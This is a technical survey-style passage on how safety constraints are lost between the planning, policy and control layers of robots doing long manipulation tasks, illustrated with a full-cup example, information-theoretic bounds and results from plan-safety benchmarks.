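# Information loss between planning, policy and control in long robotic manipulation tasks, and why safety tests of single layers do not settle the safety of the whole

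## How a layered robot carries out a long task

Robotic manipulation is the use of robot arms and hands to move, open, assemble or otherwise change objects. Roboticists call a manipulation task long-horizon when it has many steps that depend on one another, so that a mistake in an early step can spoil a later one. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a typical case in which a robot emptied a dishwasher, stacked the dishes in cabinets across the room, then reloaded and started the machine. The task took 61 actions over four minutes, without human help.

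Software for long manipulation tasks usually comes in layers. One layer works out the steps, another works out the movements, and a third drives the motors. A user's request passes through all of them before it affects a motor, so the robot's safety depends partly on whether the conditions in the request reach the layer that has to apply them.

### Planner, policy and controller

The planner takes the user's instruction and one or more camera images and outputs steps. It is usually a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and produces text. Some systems instead use a symbolic planner, which searches for a sequence of actions whose preconditions an engineer has written down. The policy, a learned model, takes one step of the plan, fresh camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs movements, nearly always as target positions for the joints or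 the hand. The controller converts those targets into motor torques.

Song, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, write the two upper layers as functions, which in words come to:

plan = f(observations, instruction)

action = g(observations, instruction, plan)

The plan is thus one of several inputs to the policy, and in this scheme it is optional. In *DSWAM* (2026), a robot model of this kind, the operator can switch off the planner, and the user's original instruction then goes straight to the policy.

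Many papers call the planner System 2, the policy System 1 and the controller System 0. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a roadmap from the group Grid Robotics, follows the request "Find the red cup and bring it to the dining table" through such a system. System 2 divides the task into locating, grasping, carrying and placing the cup. It calls a perception module to find the cup, then a grasping skill, and compares the new camera images with the intended result before it calls the next skill. System 1 holds the skills, which can be learned policies, perception modules or conventional motion-planning programs. System 0 continuously runs its own loop, keeping the body stable and enforcing its control limits without waiting for System 2. Commands go down through the layers, and reports on joint positions, contact and the outcome of each call come back up.

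The layers run at very different speeds. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a review of robot learning, gives 7 to 10 Hz (outputs per second) for the slow model and 120 to 200 Hz for the fast one. Two humanoid systems match those ranges. Figure's *Helix* pairs a 7-billion-parameter VLM at 7 to 9 Hz with an 80-million-parameter policy at 200 Hz, and NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) runs its two modules at 10 and 120 Hz. Below these two models, the loop that drives a joint runs at up to 1,000 Hz. In Figure's newer robot, a small neural network issues motor commands at that rate and replaces about 109,000 lines of hand-written controller code.

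In both of those humanoids, the slow model runs at 7 to 10 Hz and passes the fast one a set of internal numbers. A planner that writes out readable steps is much slower. *DSWAM* sends its planner five recent camera frames every two seconds, and the policy works from the returned step until the next reply. General-purpose models take longer still. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can give gripper positions directly, but it pauses for seconds at a time between movements, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. When Astra writes a program for the robot instead, one call takes tens of seconds, according to Zhang and Deng. The policy figure is also at the fast end, since they report that most policies issue targets at 5 to 50 Hz.

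### From images to torques

Most of the policies in these systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are vision-language models (VLMs) trained further to output robot actions. Google's RT-2 of 2023 was the first. Williams recounts that its developers trained an existing model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to turn a text prompt and a camera image into the position and rotation of a gripper. Its largest version produced one to three commands a second. Newer VLAs add a smaller network that specialises in movement. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe one from the company Physical Intelligence, with a VLM of 4 billion parameters and an "action expert" of 860 million.

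One pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds by Zhang and Deng's figures, but the joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. Developers therefore have the policy output a short run of movements at once, called an action chunk. The robot executes all or part of the chunk before switching to movements from a newer prediction. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps the policy predicts, H, from the number the robot executes before the next prediction, K, which can be at most H. For π0.7, H is 50 and K is 15 or 25. At 50 targets a second, a chunk covers one second of movement, of which the robot executes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

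The 120 Hz given above for *GR00T N1* is the rate of individual movements, not of chunks. The network needs about 64 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 actions, so it can produce at most about 15 new chunks a second, however smoothly the arm moves in between.

The controller's part is simpler to write down. In a common design, each joint has a servo that repeatedly computes

torque = k₁ × (target position − actual position) + k₂ × (target velocity − actual velocity)

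with constants k₁ and k₂, the gains, that an engineer has usually fixed in advance. This formula also determines how hard the robot presses. Suppose the policy gives a target one centimetre below the surface of a table. The hand stops at the surface, the position error stays, and the arm pushes down with a force that follows from the error and the gains. The policy's output contains a position and, in all but a minority of systems, no force at all.

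Engineers can add a safety filter between the policy and the controller. The filter checks each proposed action against a stated limit and blocks or changes any action that would break it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as rigorous tools for low-level constraints, given a model of how the robot and its surroundings move.

### The forms in which a plan reaches the policy

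The interface between two layers is the form in which one passes its result to the other. Developers have tried many interfaces between planner and policy. Zhang and Deng compare sentences, images and learned vectors, and find that the forms easiest for people to read carry the least detail about the movement. Gao and colleagues add programs and geometric targets to the list.

| Form | What it can carry | Its limits |
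|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The object and the action, in words that a person can read and correct | Little about pose (position and orientation), nothing about contact or timing |
| Program | Order, loops, conditions and numerical values | Only what the available perception and motion routines can measure or do |
| Waypoints and other geometric targets | Positions, paths and spatial relations, which software can check before the robot moves | No grip force, no slippage |
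| Subgoal image | The layout of the scene after the step, including which things should touch | No force, no timing |
| Learned vector | More than any of the others | People cannot read it, and developers must train it together with the policy that uses it |

A sentence is the most common choice, but Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. They therefore also give π0.7 subgoal images. A separate image generator draws the scene as it should look shortly afterwards, from the base camera and the wrist cameras, and the wrist views show the intended position of the gripper. The system requests new images when the step changes, or after four seconds if it has not. The rest of the prompt holds the overall task, the current step, a desired duration, a quality score from 1 to 5, a label for mistakes and a choice between joint and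 hand coordinates, but it has no field for force. A policy can thus receive some timing information, as a duration for the whole task, if its developers trained it with such a label.

Some systems pass only images from the planner to the policy. In *Dream What I Can* (2026), the planner learns from video and predicts a short series of future scenes, and a separately trained policy produces movements toward them. The two networks share only these images, and a developer can swap in another policy that accepts image goals. At the other extreme, Helix's VLM compresses the command and the scene into a single vector. Figure trained the VLM and the policy together, using errors in the movements to correct the VLM as well, and nobody chose what each number in the vector stands for.

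The form in which a plan is passed to the policy is a design decision separate from the plan itself. *COMPASS* (2026) passes the same plan to the same policy as a sentence, as waypoints, or as a "task field". A task field is a mathematical function that a VLM prepares before the robot starts and that software then uses to check every action chunk.

Not every robot has a visible boundary between planner and policy. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a single VLA that first writes short steps in ordinary language, such as moving the gripper left toward the clothes, and then outputs the movements. *GR00T N1* keeps two modules, but NVIDIA trained them jointly and presents them as one VLA. Other developers remove the VLA. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls the chain of VLM, VLA and controller a common approach to humanoid robots, but connects the VLM directly to a library of skills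 for walking, picking, placing and opening drawers. The words planner, policy and controller therefore refer to jobs, and as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* also notes, a model may do several of these jobs or share one with other models.

### A full cup, an empty cup and a laptop

Suppose a kitchen robot is told, "Carry the full cup to the table, keep it upright and away from the laptop, and set it down gently." Two identical-looking cups stand on the counter, and only one is full. The goal is a cup on the table. Most of the rest of the instruction consists of constraints, which are conditions on how the robot may reach the goal.

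One requirement is that the robot take the right cup. The cups look the same from the side, so the robot has to look into them from above, or lift one to gauge its weight, and then keep track of which is which.

Several requirements are spatial. The cup has to stay close to upright and end up on the table, and both the cup and the arm have to keep some distance from the laptop. The user gave no exact distance or angle, so if a layer needs one, an engineer or another layer has to supply it.

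Order and duration matter too. The robot has to know which cup is full before it carries one to the table, and it may let go of that cup only once the cup is standing there. "Upright" is a requirement on duration as well as position, because the cup must stay upright from the lift to the release. A photograph of the cup standing on the table at the end would not show whether the robot had tilted it on the way.

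The last group concerns how hard the robot grips and presses. The fingers must grip a full cup, which is heavier than its twin, firmly enough to hold it without crushing it. "Gently" limits how fast and how hard the cup meets the table. Either force is difficult to judge from camera images, and the servo formula above shows that the downward push depends partly on gains that neither the planner nor the policy sets.

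Moving a robot from place to place rarely combines all of this. A wheeled robot crossing the kitchen needs a destination and a route, but it should touch nothing except the floor. A walking robot makes contact at every step, but it can keep its balance without information about which cup is full. Song and colleagues distinguish these tasks by the purpose of contact: navigation and locomotion mainly regulate the robot's own motion, whereas manipulation deliberately changes the state of other objects.

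Kim and colleagues compare the same fields on five factors: long chains of dependent steps, instructions that need interpretation, physical contact, unsafe behaviour that can go unnoticed when a task is completed, and close coupling between planning, policy and execution. They rate all five as central to manipulation, but only the long chain as central to navigation and only contact as central to locomotion. The ratings are their own qualitative judgements, based on a selection of representative papers, and the fields overlap in practice. For example, a humanoid carrying the full cup across the kitchen has to balance and manipulate at the same time.

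## When losing information between layers makes a robot unsafe

Planners can handle long tasks because they leave detail out. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) described ABSTRIPS, a planning program that first solved a problem in outline and then added detail level by level, which greatly increased the range of problems it could solve. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) presented a system whose symbolic rules solve problems with 10,000 relevant objects in under a minute, not counting the time spent computing the movements.

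Missing detail is therefore a fault only when the policy needs it to act safely and has no other way to get it.

### A test for harmful loss

As in the two functions given earlier, the policy in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) chooses its actions from an intermediate goal, which we call the message, m, and its own observation, o.

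In any given situation, some actions would advance the current step without breaking any of the user's conditions. Call these the safe actions. A loss of information is harmful if:

two situations give the policy the same m and the same o, but no action is safe in both.

The policy cannot tell two such situations apart, so it responds to both in the same way. Every action it could take is unsafe in at least one of them, so choosing at random does not help.

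The observation o includes everything the policy has besides the message, such as a memory of earlier images. Looking into a cup from above also counts as an action. If looking is safe in both situations, the policy can look first and then choose using the new observation, so the lost information does no harm. The test allows only actions that advance the step, because standing still is nearly always safe and a robot that never moved would otherwise pass.

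Comparing situations two at a time can miss a problem. Suppose three identical cups, A, B and C, stand on the counter. One is scalding, and the robot may take either of the others. Any two of the three possible situations share a safe action. For example, if the hot cup is either A or B, the robot can take C. But no cup is safe to take in all three situations. A full check therefore has to consider all the situations with the same m and o at once.

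The test identifies only losses that no policy could repair, so a robot can still do damage when a loss passes it. Suppose the message omits "keep away from the laptop". A policy that always stays well clear of electronics avoids the harm, whether or not the user cares about the laptop, but a less cautious policy may not. Such defaults also stop working when users want different things, for example when someone asks for the cup right beside the laptop.

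### The two identical cups

In the kitchen example, suppose the planner has stored which of the two identical-looking cups is full but sends the policy only the message "take the cup". The policy cannot look inside the cups or lift them to compare their weights. Suppose also that the full cup is on the left 70% of the time.

The policy does best by always taking the left cup, and it is then wrong 30% of the time. A policy that takes the left cup with probability q is wrong with probability

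0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q

which is smallest, at 0.3, when q is 1. A larger network or more training data cannot lower that figure. A different message can: "take the left cup" or "take the right cup", whichever applies, brings the error to zero if the policy follows it.

Information theory measures the missing information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Here the odds are 70 to 30, so the loss is slightly smaller:

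−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

The number of bits lost does not measure harm. If cups come in eight equally common colours, leaving the colour out of the message loses 3 bits, but this does not matter for the task. Omitting whether a cup is scalding, when one in a hundred is, loses only about 0.08 bits, but somebody may get burnt.

In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) proved a general version of this point by deriving an upper limit on a robot's average reward that holds for every possible policy. For a single decision, the limit depends on how much the robot's sensors reveal about the situation and how well the robot could do without sensing anything. In their example, a drone flying between obstacles can manage with a very noisy depth sensor if the same gap is always open, because a fixed sequence of movements gets it through.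 If the gap moves, the same sensor may limit what any policy can achieve.

Their formula also applies to the cups if we treat the message as a sensor reading. With an uninformative message, the limit is the 70% calculated above. A vague message that carries 0.1 bits about which cup is full raises the limit to about 86%, so at least about 14% of the choices would still be wrong.

### How much of a constraint can reach the action

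A standard result, the data-processing inequality, sets a similar limit for constraints. Let C be a constraint that varies from one request to the next, M the message, O the policy's observation and A its action. If C can reach the policy only through M, then

I(C;A|O) ≤ I(C;M|O)

Each side is a conditional mutual information. The right side is how much the message reveals about the constraint to someone who already has the policy's observation, and the left side is how much the robot's action reveals to the same person. Under the inequality, the action cannot depend on the constraint more closely than the message did. In the cup example, the message is always "take the cup", so the right side is zero and the robot takes the left cup equally often whichever cup is full.

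The proof takes one line. The information that M and A together give about C can be added up in either order:

I(C;M|O) + I(C;A|M,O) = I(C;A|O) + I(C;M|A,O)

The second term on the left is zero because the policy's only inputs are M and O. The last term on the right cannot be negative.

The condition that C passes only through M is easy to overlook. Many policies, including π0.7, receive the overall task as well as the current step. M must then include everything the policy receives from above, because a constraint missing from the plan may still reach the policy through the overall task.

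Both sides of the inequality must also use the same observation. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) applies the inequality to a VLA but replaces the image on one side with a compressed version, which is not always valid. For example, if an image fully determines both the instruction and the action, the two share no further information once the image is given, but they would still be strongly correlated given only a compressed version that discards most of the image.

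The inequality gives only an upper bound, so a policy can receive a perfectly clear message and still ignore it. A high value on the left side also does not mean that the robot obeys. A robot that always took the empty cup would score the full 0.88 bits, because an observer could always work out from its choice which cup was full.

### Left out, blurred, ignored or out of date

Information about a constraint can fail to affect the action in four ways, and they need different repairs.

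It can be left out, as in "take the cup". The planner has the fact and the message does not contain it.

Information can be blurred when the message keeps the subject but drops the precision that the policy needs. Kim and colleagues give the example of a planner that reduces a cluttered scene to the label "reachable". The label is the same for a cup standing alone and for one surrounded by glasses. *A Morphology-Invariant Symbolic Interface Enables Multi-Step Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026) measured how much such coarseness can lower success rates. Simulated robot arms had to reach two to four targets in order, and the message gave the offset from the hand to the current target. With exact coordinates, policies transferred from one arm to another completed 59% of attempts. They completed 46 to 51% when the message sorted the offset into 78 combinations of direction and distance,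 and 10% when it passed through a code built from eight reference points, about three bits in all. The experiment had no safety condition, but a message about how near the hand may come to a laptop could lose precision in the same way.

A policy can receive the information it needs and still ignore it. For example, a policy that receives the message "take the right-hand cup" may reach left if the correct cup was on the left in nearly all the training demonstrations. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) explains how training allows this. The policy usually receives the images and the instruction as well as the plan, and training it to copy demonstrations does not force it to use the plan if the other inputs predict the movements just as well.

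Finally, the information can be out of date. Suppose the planner sends "take the left cup", and someone then swaps the cups. The message was correct and precise when sent, but the policy follows it to the wrong cup. If the planner receives new frames only every two seconds, as in *DSWAM*, the swap can easily happen between messages. Gao and colleagues suggest recording each subgoal's age, which helps to find stale guidance, though age alone does not show whether anything has changed.

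When a message omits or blurs information, the data-processing inequality limits what the policy can do. Further training of the policy cannot restore that information, so developers have to change the message or give the policy another source. The inequality does not rule out a policy that ignores information the message does contain, and developers have to fix that failure in the policy and its training. When the message is outdated, C has to mean the constraint at the moment the robot acts. An old message may carry little information about that constraint, and more frequent messages help only if the planner has noticed the change.

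### State abstraction and downward refinement

Long before VLAs, researchers in planning and reinforcement learning asked what a simplified description of the world must keep. Their usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. A state abstraction groups several states and treats them as the same. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts such abstractions into five types by what they preserve. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the results.

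The most detailed type of state abstraction preserves the immediate reward and the probabilities of what happens next. The next two preserve the long-run value of every action, one under all policies and the other under the best policy. The fourth preserves only the best action and its value, and the coarsest preserves only the best action. An agent that plans with any of the first four finds a policy that is also optimal in the full problem, but an agent that plans with the coarsest may not.

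The best action is all that the agent needs in any given state, but that result arises when the agent also uses the simplified description to decide where to go. Suppose a robot can carry a cup to either of two shelves, one solid and one wobbly, and the best next action at both is to put the cup down. A description that merges the shelves keeps the right action for each but hides the difference between them, so the planner may choose the wobbly shelf because it is nearer.

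The test for harmful loss is more lenient than these criteria because it requires a shared safe action, not a shared best one. A full cup and a half-full cup may have different ideal speeds, but carrying either slowly and level is safe. Because real situations are rarely identical, *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies abstractions that group states that are only similar, and bounds how much value the agent loses. But the bound applies to expected reward, and a small expected loss can reflect a rare but serious accident.

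A related idea in hierarchical planning, the downward refinement property, concerns whole plans. In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) say that a hierarchy has this property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, every abstract solution can be filled in to give a detailed one without changing the abstract plan. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they call this a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice" and replace it with a probability p that a solution at one level can be filled in at the next. The original property is the case p = 1. In experiments, abstraction sped up planning only where most abstract solutions could be filled in, and sometimes slowed it elsewhere.

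Robot arms fail this requirement for ordinary geometric reasons. *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning* (Yan, Mengdibayev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a symbolic plan to grasp an object that the arm cannot grasp without hitting the objects around it. In the systems the paper studies, the motion software reports the failure and the planner tries again, which takes extra time. A learned policy has no such built-in check and outputs movements for whatever step it receives, so an impossible step can end in a collision.

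Even when the property holds, it does not guarantee safety. Chen and colleagues restate it for actions with uncertain outcomes. Every high-level solution must have a low-level policy in which each step either stays in the same abstract state or moves to one that the plan allows. If the abstract states are "holding the cup" and "cup on table", a robot that spills half the contents on the way still satisfies this condition, because the spill happens within one abstract state and the planner cannot represent it. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) uses a condition that sounds stricter, called sound abstraction, which requires that whatever the abstract plan achieves also holds after some detailed version of it. This has the same limit, since it covers only conditions that the abstract description can express.

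Both notions also require only that a suitable detailed version exists, and the layer below may choose a different one. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with a mobile robot that must never enter a construction area. The plan is a single step, "go to the hall". It passes a safety check because the construction area does not appear in it, but the shortest route runs through that area. In 12 test cases built around such hidden hazards, the check accepted every plan, then rejected every one once software had written out the route. The paper's method certifies a plan only if every route that the navigation software might take is safe. A safe detour is not enough unless the robot can be made to take it. The tests used maps without a physical robot, and the certificate is reliable only if the map is accurate and the list of possible routes is complete.

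### What the policy can recover from the scene

The definition counts any fact the policy can observe as part of o, so omitting that fact from the message does no harm. For example, if the message omits where the table is, the policy can see the table through its cameras. How many of the omitted facts the policy can observe in practice is an empirical question.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested an extreme case. They trained a VLA on images alone, with the instruction hidden, and compared it with the same kind of model trained normally. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks in four sets, the success rates were:

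| Task set | Images only | Images and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three sets, each scene goes with a single task, so the policy can infer the task from the image alone. In the Goal set, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear with several different instructions, and the policy without words nearly always fails. The objection holds for the first three sets but fails for the Goal set, where the user could choose among tasks. The same experiment helps explain why policies ignore messages. Lian and colleagues point out that, given the image, the information shared by actions and instructions cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If the training scenes leave almost no uncertainty, the policy can learn almost nothing from the words.

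A user's wishes are the clearest example of information that a camera cannot capture. An image can show a laptop on the table, but not whether this user minds having a cup beside it.

History is a harder case because a policy with memory could in principle reconstruct it. In the experiment with several targets described above, the policy needed to know which target came next. Without this information, policies trained and tested on the same arm reached a single target in 63% of attempts, two targets in 7%, and three or four almost never, while with it they completed 56% of attempts with four targets. When the uninformed policy was given a memory and tuned separately for each arm, it reached single targets about as well as before but completed fewer than 1% of the longer sequences. Yet a simple counter that advanced to the next target whenever the hand came close enough to the current one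 reproduced the informed policy's results exactly, using only the robot's own observations. The information was therefore available, but training by imitation had not taught the network to extract it, though other training methods might.

A robot can learn an object's weight by handling it. Noseworthy's *Adaptive Abstractions for Robust Hierarchical Manipulation Planning* notes that a robot may have no sensor reading for how the mass in a box is distributed. It describes a network trained to estimate such properties from the robot's earlier interactions with an object, which helped an arm grasp heavy things. An arm could similarly find a full cup among several by lifting each in turn. But the estimate comes only after contact, so if the first grip is too weak for a full cup, the robot detects this only as the cup slips. Temperature may remain unknown even after contact, because ordinary cameras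 do not show it and many grippers cannot sense it. A robot could therefore hand over a scalding cup without any sign that it was hot.

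## From instruction and scene to plan: constraints left out or misread

The planner turns a sentence and some camera images into a list of steps. To do this, it identifies the objects the user means, describes the scene in a form it can use for planning, converts the user's restrictions into conditions, and puts the steps in order. Some systems use separate software for each of these tasks, while others use a single VLM reply for all of them. If a condition is lost at this stage, later stages seldom restore it.

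### Which cup the user means

In robotics, grounding means linking words to things in the scene. For the kitchen request, the planner has to match "the full cup", "the table" and "the laptop" to objects in the image. The table and the laptop are easy to match, but the two cups look alike. A good planner adds a step to look inside them, while a poor one picks a cup without checking.

A planner can also pick the right object and then write a step that doesn't clearly identify it. Jung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild*, measured how often plans point to the right places. Their benchmark, GroundedPlanBench, has 1,009 test episodes based on 308 real scenes. The planner receives one image and an instruction and may use four actions: open, close, grasp and place. For each action it must mark the image, with a point for placing and a box around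 the object for the other three. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A plan counts as correct only if every action in it is correct.

Gemini-3-Flash did best. With explicit instructions, it got 67.2% of short plans (one to four actions) and 42.7% of long plans (nine to 26) right. With abstract instructions, like "tidy up the table", it got 57.1% and 17.9% right. With explicit instructions, it got 72% to 75% of individual actions right at every plan length, so the long plans failed mostly because they had more actions to get wrong.

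In many robots, the planner describes each step in words and a separate model finds the object. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the planner, this arrangement got 12.6% of medium-length plans right, against 30.8% when the planner marked the places itself. In one example, the scene contained identical napkins, and the separate model matched some steps to the wrong ones. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. It got 3.4% of short plans right when it drew its own boxes and 41.8% when another model located the objects, so having the planner mark places helps only if it can do so accurately. Training can help. After Jung and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B on about 43,000 plans extracted from robot videos, its success rate with a real arm rose from 10% to 70%, though on only ten tasks.

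Even a precise phrase such as "the left cup" depends on the point of view. *Spa-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a real arm can choose objects by their state, size or position, defines all directions from the robot's side. A user facing the robot across the counter would use the same phrase for the other cup.

### A scene made of true-or-false statements

A symbolic planner cannot work from an image. It needs a list of statements, called predicates, each of which is either true or false:

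on(cup1, counter), full(cup1), reachable(cup1)

The usual format is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which become true afterwards. Picking up cup1 might require reachable(cup1) and an empty hand, and it makes holding(cup1) true. A VLM that writes its plan in ordinary sentences does not need these definitions, but developers often use them to check the plan.

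If nobody has defined a predicate for "full", the planner treats the two cups as identical. A coarse predicate such as "reachable" can leave a system stuck, as Kim and colleagues describe, because the planner keeps proposing a grasp that the motion software rejects. A statement in the scene description can also be wrong, as when it lists a cabinet door as free but the door is jammed from inside.

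Missing statements cause a less obvious problem because standard PDDL counts anything absent from the initial description as false. The planner therefore treats a cup whose temperature nobody has measured as not hot.

Language models seem to have more trouble with the states of single objects, such as "full", "hot" or "slippery", than with relations between objects, such as one object being on another. In *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to write the goals of household tasks as predicates, including the conditions needed for safety. In tasks with a hidden hazard, GPT-4o produced 86.8% of the required relations but 74.2% of the required single-object states. The six models that planned best all did worse on single-object states than on relations.

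### Writing "upright until set down" as a formula

A description of the goal alone cannot express "keep it upright". Engineers often write such restrictions in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p is true at every moment from now on, and ◇p that p is true now or at some later moment. p U q, read "p until q", means that q eventually becomes true and that p is true at every moment before then. The restriction on the cup becomes:

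□(lifted → (upright U set_down))

The formula means that whenever the robot lifts the cup, the cup stays upright until the robot sets it down on the table, and that the robot does eventually set it down. "lifted" is true at the moment the gripper raises the cup off the counter, and "set_down" is true once the cup stands on the table and the hand has let go. With these definitions and a limit for "upright", such as a tilt of less than ten degrees, software can check a plan against the formula.

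"Gently" is harder to include because the planner's vocabulary may have no predicate for force. The word may then disappear without any software reporting an error.

A formula can be grammatically correct and still mean the wrong thing. Suppose a language model translates the request as

□(lifted → ◇(upright ∧ set_down))

where ∧ means "and". This requires the lifted cup to end up standing upright on the table. A robot that tips the cup over halfway and straightens it before putting it down satisfies the formula, and the user gets an upright, empty cup. A planner that works from this formula will solve the wrong task correctly.

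The original formula can also fail through vacuous satisfaction, in which an "if … then" rule is satisfied because the "if" part never becomes true. If the robot pushes the cup onto a tray and carries the tray, the gripper never raises the cup itself, so "lifted" stays false and the plan passes however much the tray tilts. A plan in which the robot does nothing also passes. Engineers can guard against this by also checking whether the trigger occurs in the plan, or by basing the rule on the cup's height instead of on the gripper.

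Rules can also be too strict. The user asked for the cup to stay "away from the laptop", which an engineer might translate as at least 50 centimetres away. If the laptop is in the middle of a table 80 centimetres square, no point on the table is that far from it, so no plan exists. A robot that stops and reports this does no harm, but a person or language model relaxing the rules for the next attempt may drop the wrong one. Kim and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which the translation omits something the user took for granted. For example, a plan could follow every written rule about the laptop and still leave the cup half over the edge of the table.

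### What a guaranteed translation guarantees

One way to reduce mistranslation is to measure how uncertain the language model is and ask for help when needed. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it gives the model the same question several times and counts how often each answer comes back, treating synonyms such as "car" and "vehicle" as one answer. It keeps the answers whose share reaches a threshold. If only one remains, that is the next symbol. If several remain, it repeats the procedure with a second model and keeps only the answers that remain for both models. If there is still more than one, the user chooses.

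The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error rates from past examples. It needs a set of D sample instructions with known correct formulas. Each sample gets the score

r = 1 − (the lowest share that a correct symbol received at any step from either model)

For a chosen error rate α, the method sorts the scores from low to high and takes the score q in position (D + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The threshold is 1 − q. For example, with D = 100 samples and α = 0.05, q is the 96th score. If q = 0.7, the method keeps every answer that came back at least 30% of the time.

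The paper proves that the finished formula is then equivalent to the instruction with probability at least 1 − α. Equivalent means that exactly the same plans satisfy both. In tests, the method reached success rates such as 99%, and the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

The probability is an average over instructions from the same source as the samples, so it does not apply to any single instruction. It may also not hold in a household whose requests differ from the samples, although the method did well in the paper's own tests of such shifts. The proof assumes that the user chooses correctly when prompted. At a 1% error rate, a robot that receives 50 instructions a day would mistranslate about one every two days.

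The guarantee also covers only the translation into a formula, since Sundarsingh and colleagues leave the planning to other software. The basic statements in their formulas mostly describe the robot applying a skill to an object or place, such as picking up a red box, so a developer would first have to add "upright" to the vocabulary. Even a perfect translation of the kitchen request would contain nothing about a hot cup, because the user did not mention one. A later method, *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), combines conformal prediction with a check of the formula's meaning, which addresses mistranslation but not omissions by the user.

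### Ordering the steps and checking the movements

A symbolic planner orders steps according to their preconditions. If taking a cup requires the robot to have confirmed that the cup is full, the planner has to put that check first. If the engineer left that precondition out, the shortest plan has the robot take a cup without checking whether it is full.

A step's preconditions do not show whether the arm can carry it out, so task-and-motion planning (TAMP) searches for the steps and the movements together. For example, the symbolic planner may propose picking up the left cup. Other routines then generate possible grasps, calculate joint angles that would bring the hand to the cup, and search for a collision-free path. If every grasp fails because a glass is in the way, the symbolic planner can try moving the glass first. In some newer systems, a language model receives the reason for the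 failure and revises the plan.

TAMP thus recovers much of the information lost in a coarse predicate such as "reachable", because it replaces the label with a calculation. It can also keep the cup level and away from the laptop along the whole path, if someone has specified these limits.

Task and motion planning (TAMP) cannot work out which cup is full or restore a restriction lost when the instruction was translated. The collision check covers only the objects in the robot's model of the scene, so it may miss a glass hidden behind the cups or one that somebody puts down after planning. A collision-free path also does not determine how firmly the fingers should hold the cup or how hard the cup lands. Many robots with a vision-language-action model (VLA) do not use TAMP.

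### Refusing dangerous requests and planning safe ones

Early benchmarks of plan safety mostly tested whether a planner would notice danger. *EARBench* (2024) used language models to invent risky scenes and an image generator to illustrate them, then scored the plans automatically. None of the mainstream models it tested had satisfactory risk awareness.

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine planner designs on 750 tasks in a simulated home. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, no design refused more than 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions, such as one to break a vase. Another 50 tasks were closer to the kitchen request because their instructions were long and included a safety requirement. In one, the robot had to cook a potato, turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on, and then water a plant. The best design, which had a memory module, completed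 70% of these tasks safely and 11% unsafely, and left 19% incomplete. Another design was unsafe in only 2% but failed to complete 96%, so a low rate of unsafe plans may only mean that a planner rarely finishes.

Son and colleagues' SAFEL framework tests the two abilities separately. In the first part, models have to refuse openly harmful commands, and nearly all of them refused between 82.8% and 99.1%. In the second, the situation makes a harmless command dangerous, as when someone asks the robot to toast a sandwich still in a flammable wrapper. The model should accept the command and plan a safe way to carry it out. Every model accepted all of these commands, but the best one, OpenAI's o1, produced a safe and workable plan for only 44.75%. Missing steps, such as removing the wrapper, accounted for 34 of its 55 percentage points of failure. Another 12 points came from PDDL syntax errors,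 which ordinary software would catch before the robot moved.

Two benchmarks from 2026 used newer models and much larger tests. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,279 tasks in which an action is dangerous only under certain conditions. In one, a user tells the robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Putting the knife on the table completes the task but leaves it within the child's reach, while putting it in a drawer is safe. The model plans from a description of the scene. Software then checks the plan against a list of dangers that the model was not shown.

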